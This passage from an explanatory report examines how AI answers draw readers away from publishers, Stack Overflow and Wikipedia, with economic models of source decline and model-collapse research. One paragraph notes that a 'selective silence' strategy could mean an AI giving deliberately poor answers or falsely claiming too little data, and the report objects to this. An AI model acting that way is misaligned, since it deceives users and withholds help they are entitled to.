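In March 2026, before Szpunar gave his opinion, *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) criticised the Hungarian court's questions. The society, a group of academics that takes no funding from interested parties, said the questions confused chatbots, language models and search engines with one another, and the press publishers' right with authors' copyright. It recommended that the Court focus on the AI's answers, which is largely what Szpunar did.

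Its larger concern was that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which foreign multinationals sell AI services without solving the problems of authors' consent and pay. Szpunar's test limits that risk because a chatbot that takes facts from open pages and writes its own sentences wouldn't need a licence under Article 15. The risk would be greater if the Court required permission for grounding in general.

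Bonadio and colleagues, including Guadamuz, interpret the right more narrowly. They argue that a summary which paraphrases an article within the limits of "very short extracts" falls outside Article 15 and doesn't bring the article to a new public. They and Szpunar would agree about a one-sentence answer about a storm, but could disagree about a longer summary, since Szpunar considered that the use in this case wasn't "manifestly free" under Article 15. The Court may have to settle this because the directive doesn't say how short an extract must be.

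Bonadio and colleagues are less convincing when they say that users, rather than the company that runs a chatbot, are responsible for what it produces. The person who asked for the dolphin summary did name the website. But users don't decide how closely a chatbot follows an article, and Article 15 exempts private use by individuals. If only the user were responsible, a publisher would often have nobody to sue. Bonadio and colleagues do support paying creators, through collective licensing or a payment required by law, but they object to using the publishers' right to do it.

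Schrepel focuses on economics. He counts 34 points in the opinion that contain claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. One is that chatbots might complement the press instead of replacing it. Schrepel found no measurements of traffic, prices or substitution apart from a marketing site's figure on zero-click searches, which Google disputes. The experiment in which researchers hid AI Overviews would have been relevant, although it tested Google's search page and not the Gemini chatbot.

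The most important of these claims is about bargaining. Szpunar wrote that his interpretation "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers", because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel replies that a party is in a strong position only if it can do without a deal. A publisher that blocks Google's crawler may disappear from search, while Google can use another publisher's article. Schrepel says the opinion cites none of the five competition authorities, including Britain's, that have examined negotiations between Google and publishers.

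The German dispute over snippets supports Schrepel's argument. Axel Springer, a much larger company than Like Company, gave in to Google after two weeks, even though its headlines and links had stayed in the search results. The argument is weaker for chatbot companies that don't control a major search engine, since a publisher can block their crawlers without losing its visitors from Google. A publisher with exclusive news is also harder to replace. But Like Company depends on advertising on its open pages. A paywall would turn many visitors away, and if the company blocked Google's crawler, it could lose those who arrive through search.

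## How publishers and volunteers respond when readers stop coming

A source that loses readers to AI answers may publish less, publish something different, or carry on as before. Volunteer sites offer the best evidence of which happens because they keep a public record of every contribution, while a newspaper keeps no public record of the meetings it decided not to cover.

### Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, programmers post technical questions and other programmers answer them for free. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the monthly number of new questions has fallen by more than 99% since the site's busiest month.

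| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

These counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete the older ones, so the real fall is probably even steeper.

AI can't have caused all of the decline in new questions on Stack Overflow, because nearly half of it came before ChatGPT existed. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) blames strict moderation, which began in 2014 and led the site to close or mark down nearly half of new users' questions.

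In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less, to separate its effect from the earlier decline. Two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was bad at in early 2023. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, since OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. In ChatGPT's first six months, posts on Stack Overflow (questions and answers together) fell by an average of 15% relative to these sites. By the end of April 2023 the gap was about 25%. Weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, but fell by about 20,000 in those six months.

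The 25% estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and some mathematicians presumably used ChatGPT too. It is the most careful estimate, but it covers only the start of the collapse because the comparison stops in May 2023. After that, good models became available in Russia and China and got better at mathematics, so the four sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI.

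Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used traffic to other large websites to predict how many people would have visited Stack Overflow without ChatGPT. They found about a million fewer visitors a day than predicted, a fall of 12%. Questions also fell sharply compared with the same months a year earlier. Reddit communities about the same programming topics showed no decline. Burtch and colleagues think this is because people go to Reddit partly to socialize, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the growth in Reddit comments after AI Overviews launched.

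These Stack Overflow numbers are a weaker guide to other sources than they appear. When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead, the site loses both a visit and a contribution, because the question would have become part of the site, whereas a Plymouth resident who asks a chatbot about the storm takes away only a visit. The people who write Stack Overflow's answers are a better comparison for reporters, since they might lose interest as their audience shrinks.

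There is some evidence that volunteers cut back on answering. In the study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, questions fell by about 10% and all posts by 15%, so answers must have fallen by more than 15%. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking. The researchers suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people visit. However, the estimate for questions is imprecise, and the drop in experts' answers may partly reflect having fewer questions to answer. More recently, *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) described research that found expert contributors leaving.

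The two early studies reached different conclusions about newcomers, but one grouped users by earlier posts and the other looked at account age. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by only 8%, compared with about 22% for people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose, and concluded that newer users were leaving. The findings may be compatible, because someone with three earlier posts may still have a fairly new account.

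### Easy questions and hard ones

If only simple questions had disappeared, the loss might not matter much, because the site had already answered many of them and a chatbot can repeat the answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found from users' votes that the share of badly rated questions stayed about the same, so the decline wasn't limited to bad questions. But votes measure whether people liked a question rather than how hard it was.

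Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had a language model sort 54,600 questions about Python, a popular programming language, by difficulty. They checked its ratings against 124 questions that four people had all rated the same way. Before ChatGPT, about 33% of the questions were basic, 53% intermediate and 13% advanced. Three years later the shares were about 7%, 35% and 54%. (The published figures don't quite add up to 100%.)

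Advanced questions made up a larger share of a much smaller total. If the Python shares held for the whole site, the monthly numbers changed roughly like this:

| Difficulty | November 2022 | December 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 36,500 | 280 | 99% |
| Intermediate | 58,200 | 1,500 | 97% |
| Advanced | 14,400 | 2,200 | 84% |

People stopped asking the easy questions first, and later most of the hard ones. Even if all 969 questions in September 2026 had been hard, the number of hard questions would have been more than 90% lower than when ChatGPT came out.

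Han and colleagues also estimate that, after three years, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below the level its earlier trend predicted. The raw count for the whole site fell by 96%, partly because the site was already shrinking. The 80% estimate assumes that the earlier trend would have continued for those three years, which nobody can check.

The pattern across languages is better evidence that AI was responsible. All three studies found the largest losses in subjects with plenty of existing material for a model to learn from, whereas strict moderation should have driven people away from every subject. Python, for example, lost more than rarely discussed languages such as Prolog and Fortran. The timing also fits, since the share of programmers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to the surveys in Stack Overflow's *A look back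 before we look forward* (2026).

Stack Overflow's head of community says that obituaries for the site "make for compelling headlines" but treat a change in how people get knowledge as the loss of the knowledge itself (Slashdot, *Stack Overflow*, 2026). That is fair for the more than 24 million questions already in the archive, but less convincing for software released after people stopped posting. When a programmer solves a new problem with a chatbot, the solution usually stays in a private conversation, where the next programmer can't find it.

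### Wikipedia

Wikipedia has clearly lost readers, but there is little evidence that it has lost editors to AI. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier. It blamed both AI answers and social media, where many younger people now look for information. AI Overviews probably explain part of the fall, given the estimate that they cut English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5%.

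According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's summary, *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), by Lyu and colleagues, compared views and edits for popular, recently created articles that resembled ChatGPT's output and for those that didn't. The similar articles lost more views after ChatGPT's release, but the evidence that they also lost more edits was weaker. If ChatGPT drew readers away from both kinds of article, the comparison would miss the loss they shared.

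A modest effect on editing would also be easy to miss. Most people who read Wikipedia never edit it, and the regulars who do much of the editing don't need Google to find the site. But if 8% fewer people read Wikipedia, perhaps 8% fewer will start editing, and it could take years for anyone to notice the difference in the articles.

### Which sites refuse AI crawlers

Many newspapers first responded by using robots.txt files to tell AI crawlers to stay away, while still publishing for human readers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from the million most visited websites. They found that 4% of shopping sites disallowed GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training text, compared with more than 14% of sites about news and politics. This makes sense because newspapers sell the text that crawlers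 collect, while shops want chatbots to know about their products.

The differences among news sites are much larger. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined 3,668 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning. About 34% refused GPTBot, including 55% of outlets rated high for factual reporting and 4% of those rated low. Among politically neutral outlets, 58% refused it, compared with 20% of left-leaning outlets and 4% of right-leaning ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar gap using different lists of sites, with 60% of reputable news sites completely refusing at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites.

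Few of these outlets have blocked AI entirely. They blocked the program that gathers training text more often than the one that fetches a page when a ChatGPT user asks a question. The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several others allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of its competitors, a pattern Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals.

### What happens to sites that refuse

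A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers may lose some of its remaining readers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large news sites, including those of CNN and the New York Times. Twenty-four of them eventually blocked AI crawlers, mostly in the second half of 2023. Because they did so at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare each one with sites that hadn't blocked crawlers yet or never did. In the April 2026 version of the paper, visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after a site blocked the crawlers. Three separate sources of traffic data gave similar figures. One of them tracks browsing in American households, so the lost visits probably weren't all from crawlers.

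This result is less certain than the three matching figures suggest, because only one is statistically significant at the usual 5% level and the effect is no longer significant after about 20 weeks. News sites ranked between 101st and 500th by traffic showed no sign of a loss.

It's also hard to see how blocking could have done so much damage so quickly. Zhao and Berman think that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking couldn't change what a model had already learned in training, and in 2023 the free version of ChatGPT couldn't search the web. Zhao and Berman do rule out some other explanations. Traffic wasn't already falling faster at the sites that were about to block, and 19 of the 24 changed nothing else in their robots.txt files. Even so, with so few sites, unrelated events at a handful of them could account for much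 of a 7% drop.

Their explanation would be more plausible now that AI answers routinely cite web pages. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google Search and Gemini in December 2025 and recorded the sources of any AI Overviews. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC and Reuters, even though Google Search and AI Overviews each used them for at least 20 queries. All 21 had asked for this by opting out through Google-Extended, which is supposed to keep a site's pages out of Gemini's training and grounding.

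AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search results to cite sites that had opted out through Google-Extended, even though Google says the opt-out doesn't affect overviews. The difference remained after Grossman and colleagues allowed for each site's popularity and subject, but they describe their analysis as descriptive, so the opt-out may not be the cause. For example, sites that opt out may also be more likely to have paywalls. Sites probably lose few visits directly from missing these citations, since people rarely click the links inside overviews.

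### What newspapers publish now

Zhao and Berman also counted the components of pages on the 30 news sites over time and compared the trends with those at 100 large retail sites. After November 2022, interactive elements grew by 68% relative to the retailers, and advertising and tracking components by 50%. Zhao and Berman conclude that newspapers are moving towards richer pages that AI can't easily copy.

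The data support a less flattering interpretation, that newspapers may be using more advertising and forms to earn more from each remaining visitor. "Interactive elements" here means buttons and form fields, so a newsletter sign-up box counts as much as an interactive map. The number of images and videos didn't grow significantly faster at newspapers than at the retailers.

The same comparison shows a 31% fall in article elements, but these are pieces of code that mark out sections of a page, so the fall doesn't mean 31% fewer stories. A rough count of web addresses gives a better idea of output. There were moderately fewer new article addresses and substantially more image addresses. That fits a small cut in written stories, but Zhao and Berman don't show that AI caused it.

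They found no sign that newsrooms were cutting reporters first. Job adverts for writers and editors declined after the pandemic hiring boom, but more slowly than adverts for other jobs at the same companies. But adverts measure hiring, not layoffs, so a newspaper could have dismissed reporters without affecting the result.

The timing limits all of this evidence. Zhao and Berman focus on the period before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. Until then, search visits to these newspapers had held steady and only direct visits had slipped. Search visits fell after the launch, but Google also changed how it ranks pages in August 2024, so overviews may not explain the whole drop. Facebook had also been sending fewer readers to news sites, and local newspapers had long been losing advertisers to the web. If a newspaper dismisses a reporter in 2026, its accounts may show a loss but not which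 of these changes caused it.

### Where output has measurably fallen

Stack Overflow is the only closely studied source where researchers have convincingly linked a large fall in new material to AI. Wikipedia has lost views, with at most a faint effect on edits. Large newspapers have lost visits and have restricted access, but nobody has shown that AI has made them report less. The evidence for small publishers is mostly individual cases, such as the closure of the travel blog The Planet D. Such a case may show what happened to one site, but not how many others would have closed anyway.

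These differences probably have a lot to do with how each site gets its material. Stack Overflow's questions came from the same people who switched to chatbots, so the supply fell almost as soon as they left. At the Plymouth Independent, the effect would be slower, because losing visitors would shrink the budget only once donations fell. But the cut could then be large, because a newsroom with three paid staff loses a third of them when one person leaves, whereas a national newspaper can reduce its output by 5%.

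## Models of when answering less serves users better

Several economists and computer scientists have modelled a cycle in which AI answers draw readers away from sources, the sources publish less, and the answers get worse. Nobody has yet observed the whole cycle, but in some of the models users do better in the long run if an AI answer system answers less fully than it could.

In *When Search Eats the Web*, Sylvain Peyronnet treats the pages that crawlers can read as a shared resource, like a fishery. Every answer system can use them, and none has to pay for their upkeep. Unlike fishing, crawling leaves the resource in place, but an answer can replace a visit that would have helped pay for the next page.

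The extraction rate, e, is the share of a page's value that the system keeps without sending a visit back to the source. At e = 0, the system works like an old search engine, and all the value returns to the source through visits. At e = 1, the system answers every question completely, and nobody visits the source.

### Which publishers leave first

Publishers in the model differ in quality, θ, which runs from 0 to 1. Each publisher either admits the crawler or blocks it, whichever earns more. A publisher that admits it earns r(1 − e)θ, where r is the revenue per unit of quality from full search traffic. A publisher that blocks it earns ωθ − κ, where ω is the revenue per unit of quality from subscriptions, licences and direct readers, and κ is the fixed cost of leaving.

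Peyronnet works through an example with r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.3. The best publisher (θ = 1) earns 1 − e if it stays and 0.3 if it leaves, so it leaves once e passes 0.70. A middling publisher (θ = 0.5) never has a reason to leave, because its alternative income of 0.3 would only cover the cost of leaving, and it would earn nothing. The best publishers leave first because the income from leaving rises with quality while the cost stays the same. This fits the finding that reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do.

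### When new pages stop replacing old ones

Pages also lose value as they age, at a rate λ of 0.05 + 0.1e in the example. The rate rises with e because Peyronnet assumes that publishers who lose visits will move towards content that an answer can't easily absorb, such as live data and interactive tools, and these date faster.

Publishers who still allow the crawler fund new pages from their revenue. The renewal rate is n = πr(1 − e)μ, where π is how much content a unit of revenue produces and μ is the combined quality of those publishers. In the example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so μ is 0.5 until a publisher leaves. With π = 1.2, n = 0.6(1 − e) for any e up to 0.70.

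If N is the volume of usable content and K is the most that the web could hold, new content arrives at nN(1 − N/K) and old content loses value at λN. The volume settles where these are equal, at N* = K(1 − λ/n). With K = 1:

- At e = 0.5, n = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and λ = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, so N* = 1 − 0.10/0.30 = 2/3.
- At e = 0.7, n = 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and λ = 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12, so N* = 1 − 0.12/0.18 = 1/3.

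Raising the extraction rate from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore halves the crawlable web, even though no publisher has left. Above 0.7 the best publishers start to leave, which reduces renewal further. At about 0.738, n equals λ. Beyond that point new pages don't replace ageing ones fast enough, and the volume shrinks towards zero. If no publisher could leave, the threshold would be about 0.786.

Peyronnet calls this extinction, but the term applies only to pages that crawlers can read. Publishers that left may still be writing for subscribers. The model also counts licence fees as income from leaving, but an AI company that pays for a licence can still use the articles. Its users may therefore lose less than the shrinking crawlable web suggests.

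### Why users can prefer fuller answers and still lose

Peyronnet makes the generous assumption that, for any given web, users always prefer AI answers with a higher extraction rate, e. A direct answer is worth a to users per unit of content and a visit is worth b, with a greater than b. Their total benefit is [ae + b(1 − e)] multiplied by the volume and average quality of the web. The paper gives no values for a and b, so the last column below assumes that a direct answer is worth twice as much as a visit. "Far-sighted" describes a system that maximises its own average payoff over the long run.

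| Extraction rate | Who would choose it | Volume of crawlable web | Long-run benefit to users (no direct answers = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A search engine that only links | 0.92 | 100 |
| 0.345 | Users, if they looked ahead | 0.78 | 115 |
| 0.537 | One far-sighted system | 0.63 | 105 |
| 0.615 | Two far-sighted systems | 0.52 | 91 |
| 0.690 | Five far-sighted systems | 0.36 | 66 |
| 0.738 | (extinction threshold) | 0 | 0 |

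The answering rate that serves users best is lower than the rate that maximizes a far-sighted system's payoff. Users and the system both lose when the web shrinks, but users also benefit from visiting pages, and the system's payoff doesn't include that benefit. If visits were worth nothing to users, the two rates would be the same.

A company would have trouble discovering this by testing what its users like. Suppose its system has an extraction rate of 0.5, and it tries 0.7 on half of its users. With the values above, those users' benefit rises by 13%, from 1.5 to 1.7 per unit of content, so the company gives everyone the fuller answers. The web then shrinks from 2/3 to 1/3, and users end up 43% worse off than before the change. If the company repeats the test, 0.7 still beats 0.5 by 13%, because both groups draw on the same smaller web. If one unit of time in the model is a year, users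 would be better off for a little over two years before the losses outweighed the gain.

Peyronnet warns that a company or regulator that adjusts the rate to measured satisfaction will go past the threshold for this reason. Satisfaction would fall over the years, but the company would have no test linking the fall to its fuller answers. The experiment that hid AI Overviews for two weeks couldn't have detected the problem either, since everyone in it searched the same web.

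### Several systems sharing one web

Competition makes restraint harder because rivals share the benefit. With five equal systems, each gets only a fifth of the benefit of its own restraint. The rate in the example rises to 0.70, stays there for 6 to 17 systems, and then rises slowly to 0.724 for 50. The rate never crosses the threshold, but the systems' combined payoff falls towards zero as their number grows.

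Those systems all plan for the long run. A single short-sighted system, which maximises only the quality of today's answers, would stop at 0.70 in the example, because going further would drive away the best publishers. With three such systems, none loses enough from a publisher's departure to limit its answers. The only outcome in which all three behave alike is that they answer everything completely and the crawlable web disappears.

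This makes a stronger case for a common rule than for one company's restraint. But the equal market shares matter, because a company with most of the market would keep most of the benefit of answering less, as Peyronnet acknowledges. Google would therefore have a better reason to answer less than a small chatbot company would.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Peyronnet chose these numbers so that publishers would start leaving before extinction, not as forecasts, and the results are sensitive to them. If a unit of revenue produced half as much content, the threshold would drop from 0.738 to 0.625, and the web would be dying out before any publisher had left. The threshold would be about 0.80 if a unit of revenue produced twice as much content, and about 0.83 if publishers didn't switch to perishable content at all.

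Nobody can say how close real systems are to these thresholds, because e combines the share of visits that answers replace, the share of value the system keeps, and the pressure publishers feel. The 38% fall in clicks caused by AI Overviews measures only part of e, and only for searches that trigger an AI Overview.

AI may change how much content each unit of revenue produces. Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, models AI that draws readers away from websites but also makes content cheaper to create, and finds that the two effects work against each other. Cheaper writing would raise Peyronnet's threshold, but it would help the Plymouth Independent less than a site that mostly rewrites press releases, because the Independent still needs someone to follow the Select Board.

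The weakest assumption is that search visits pay for all new content. Peyronnet leaves out donations, newsletters and direct visits because a publisher would have them whether or not it blocked crawlers, so they don't affect its decision to leave. But they can still pay for reporting, and the renewal equation leaves them out as well. Including them could change the result. In the example, λ can never exceed 0.15, while renewal without any extraction is 0.6. If slightly more than a quarter of that renewal came from people who would keep writing openly regardless of search traffic, new pages would outpace ageing ones at every extraction rate. The web would still shrink, but it couldn't die out.

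The model leaves out volunteers, the most obvious example of sources that might not need search visits. Even volunteers may care about losing readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience gives Wikipedia's contributors more reason to write and maintain articles, though they don't estimate whether AI Overviews have weakened that motivation. Most real sources, including donation-funded newsrooms, probably depend partly on search visits.

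The results for competing far-sighted systems also assume that each further rise in the extraction rate reduces the web's value at least as much as the one before. Peyronnet proves this for the example but not in general. The assumption could fail if advertising-funded sites closed early and grant-funded ones stayed open, because the first rises would then do most of the damage. Several systems might then settle at more than one rate. The result that users' best rate is no higher than a single system's is more robust, because it requires only that the web loses value as extraction rises and that users benefit from visits.

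Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. An AI platform that gives too little weight to future content sends too few people to its sources, and information that is expensive to produce is no longer renewed. This can happen even if every answer is accurate. Chan adds a loss that Peyronnet doesn't consider, which is that ordinary search gets worse as visits fall, because search engines use visits to judge which sources are good. More people then turn to AI.

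### Leaving some questions to people

A system could also answer most questions fully and leave certain others unanswered. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) models one AI system and one human forum when a new topic appears, such as a new programming tool. The AI starts with no data about the topic. Anyone it doesn't answer posts on the forum, and the AI learns from those posts. If it answers too many people early on, it has less to learn from later.

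In a ten-round worked example, the forum's answers are always worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI that always answers reaches an accuracy of 0.59 by the fifth round, and 71% of people use it. If the AI stays silent for the first four rounds, its accuracy is 0.70 at the start of the fifth, and 88% use it. Over all ten rounds, staying silent for the first four earns the company about 5% more revenue than always answering and gives users about 8% more benefit.

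The early silence does users almost no harm because the forum was better at first. In the second round the AI's accuracy would have been only 0.26, but 8% of people would still have used it. Once the AI is better than the forum, silence immediately hurts users, and later improvements may or may not make up for it. Taitler and Ben-Porat show that with other numbers the company can gain while users lose, or the reverse. A regulator could safely require a round of silence while accuracy is below a certain level (0.37 in the example), provided the company commits to staying silent until accuracy passes that level.

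The result grew out of an earlier model by the same two researchers. In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024), a new AI service beats the forum in the short term but can leave people worse off in the long term. The title refers to a paradox in traffic planning, where adding a road can make journeys slower.

Selective silence works less well when chatbot companies compete. Someone who gets no answer from one chatbot can ask another, so the company that withheld the answer loses a customer and the forum may not gain a post. Taitler and Ben-Porat acknowledge that every company might want more forum posts, but none might be willing to give up users to get them. They also assume that the forum stays equally useful no matter how few people visit it, which is hard to believe given the collapse in the number of questions on Stack Overflow.

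The models also assume that the AI learns only from the forum, but companies can learn from their own users' conversations as well. *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, an essay on online communities, argues that contributions that might once have gone into public collections now go into data that private companies control. A company with plenty of this data has less need to keep a forum alive, even if the public would still benefit from one.

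The model also raises a problem of honesty, because "not responding" includes giving deliberately poor answers and claiming to have too little data. Users would be right to object to either. Openly sending them to the forum would lead to the same posts without deceiving anyone.

Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, propose a version in which users don't have to give up a good answer. The AI company collects questions that its system failed to resolve and offers some of them to a forum, which decides which ones to publish. The company gets expert answers to learn from and the forum gets activity. No money changes hands, partly because volunteers might stop contributing if they felt others were profiting from their unpaid work.

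The AI company and the forum benefit from different questions. In simulations with Stack Exchange posts and three open models, the questions that were hardest for a model to predict often weren't the ones that drew the most views. Even without sharing private information, the AI company got 51% to 63% of the value it would have had if both sides had shared everything, and the forum got 58% to 70%. These results are promising, but Fono and colleagues used a model's uncertainty about a question's text to estimate how much the model would learn, and views to estimate the forum's benefit. The simulations also can't show whether volunteers would want to answer questions sent by an AI company.

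### When AI takes the easy questions

In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, Gans (2024) is more optimistic about full answers. In this model, volunteers on a site like Stack Overflow often hold back, hoping someone else will answer. Once AI handles the easy questions, the ones people still post are harder, and the next volunteer is less likely to answer them. Volunteers therefore have less reason to wait, and each takes on harder questions than before. AI and people together answer a wider range of questions than people did alone.

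Users would lose this benefit if the AI left easy questions to the forum. But the same equations imply that a randomly chosen volunteer is less likely to answer a given question than before AI arrived, because the additional answers to hard questions don't fully make up for the easy ones that AI has taken over. Gans still expects more varied training data because the combined range of answers is wider.

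The model also treats one question at a time and takes the AI's ability as fixed. If AI improves until volunteers answer nothing, Gans counts this as a gain, because the AI can then answer everything they would have. That is reasonable for old questions, but less reassuring when a new version of a programming language comes out and nobody has written about it yet.

Gans recognises two ways the optimistic result could fail. A forum funded by advertising might lose so much revenue that it closes, even if its volunteers are willing to keep answering. Volunteers might also get less out of answering if fewer readers award them reputation points, or if they resent giving free training data to AI companies. The evidence from Stack Overflow fits these worries better than it fits the optimistic result. Hard questions became a larger share of the total, as Gans would expect, but their number also fell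 sharply. Some of that fall may be harmless, since newer models can answer many hard questions.

### When people stop learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) makes a more alarming argument that doesn't involve visits or advertising. Its premise is that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who work on their own case usually also add a little to general knowledge. A programmer who fixes a rare bug benefits from the fix, but explaining it publicly mostly helps others.

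An AI that gives good advice about particular cases leaves people with much less reason to make this effort. Each person is better off today, but people publish fewer explanations, and general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. The advice then becomes less useful, because people no longer know enough to benefit from it.

How far general knowledge declines depends on how strongly people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by more than 4%, knowledge falls towards zero in any community that starts with too little of it, and in every community if the AI is accurate enough. That is a very strong response, since even at exactly 4%, a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third. With a weaker response, knowledge doesn't fall towards zero, but more accurate AI still reduces it. In both cases, under a mild technical condition,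 improving accuracy beyond a certain level makes people worse off in the long run.

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator that deliberately adds noise to AI advice. If general knowledge were already low, the regulator would block the advice completely until knowledge recovered, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. It's hard to imagine a government telling patients that it has made their medical advice less accurate so that future doctors will study harder. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call the remedy politically infeasible. They prefer another option from the same model, improving how people share what they learn, which raises welfare without making anyone's advice worse.

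Kallel and El Louadi also point out that nobody has estimated how much people reduce their effort, although the main result depends on it. Someone who saves an hour by asking an AI might use it to solve a harder problem and publish the solution. The fall in posting on Stack Overflow could also mean that people still work problems out, but in private chats and company wikis, which would be a smaller loss than if they had stopped thinking about them.

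The collapse to zero also depends on the assumption that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge. This seems too strong, since a Plymouth resident can follow an instruction to boil the tap water without knowing any microbiology. The main model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this second assumption in an extension where AI produces new knowledge, as it can in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the result. General knowledge then never disappears completely, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it.

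Gans's optimism is most plausible for questions that AI can answer from existing writing or work out for itself. The case for answering less is stronger for facts that somebody has to go and collect, such as what a storm cost Plymouth, especially if the collector depends on readers. But in Peyronnet's model, withholding the $2.5 million figure helps the resident who asked for it only if enough visits follow to pay for next year's reporting.

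## Whether weaker sources make later models worse

*When Search Eats the Web* and similar models assume that AI answers get worse when sources publish less. That could happen in three ways. AI-written text could pollute the data that developers use to train new models. Good text could be missing from that data because its publishers blocked crawlers or closed. Or the system could find no reliable page about a recent event when someone asks about it. "Model collapse" properly refers only to the damage from training on AI-written text, though people often use the term for all three.

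### Training on AI-written text

Suppose a model trains on 100 short texts about a blizzard, 99 about Boston and one about Plymouth. If it learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new texts, each has a 1% chance of being about Plymouth, so the chance that none of them is about Plymouth is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, and each later model trains only on texts written by the one before it, none of them will learn about the blizzard in Plymouth.

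The chance that Plymouth has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. Sometimes, by chance, Plymouth turns up three times in 100 and becomes more common. But if the process continues long enough, every text will be about the same town, and there is a 99% chance that the town is Boston.

The term model collapse comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. Real models also add errors of their own because they don't learn the proportions in their data perfectly. To test for collapse, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated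 the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

That experiment used harsher conditions than developers do. In the version without original data, each new model learned only from its predecessor's output. The researchers also generated the text with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual ones. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

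Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep all their earlier data. They trained a series of small models on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, prediction errors grew from round to round. When they added the output to the existing data, errors stayed the same or fell. In the blizzard example, a developer who keeps the original 100 texts can never lose Plymouth completely. If the first 100 new texts are all about Boston, Plymouth's share falls to one in 200.

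They also worked out why in a simple linear model. If new data replace old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten times the error of one. If new data are added to the old, the rounds add at most 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on times the first round's error, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times that error. A bigger dataset alone isn't enough to cap the error. If developers discard the originals but generate more text each round to make up for them, the rounds add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the total grows slowly but without limit.

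These results are reassuring about average errors but less so about rare facts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories at a kindergarten reading level, so even the "real" data came from AI. In a similar test with pictures of faces, keeping the originals greatly slowed the damage, but the generated faces still lost details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. In its mathematical model, mixing real and synthetic data doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the result as showing that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for errors that keep growing from round to round, whereas the result in *Strong Model Collapse* is about extra data no longer helping. A model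 can stop improving without getting worse, so both results may be right.

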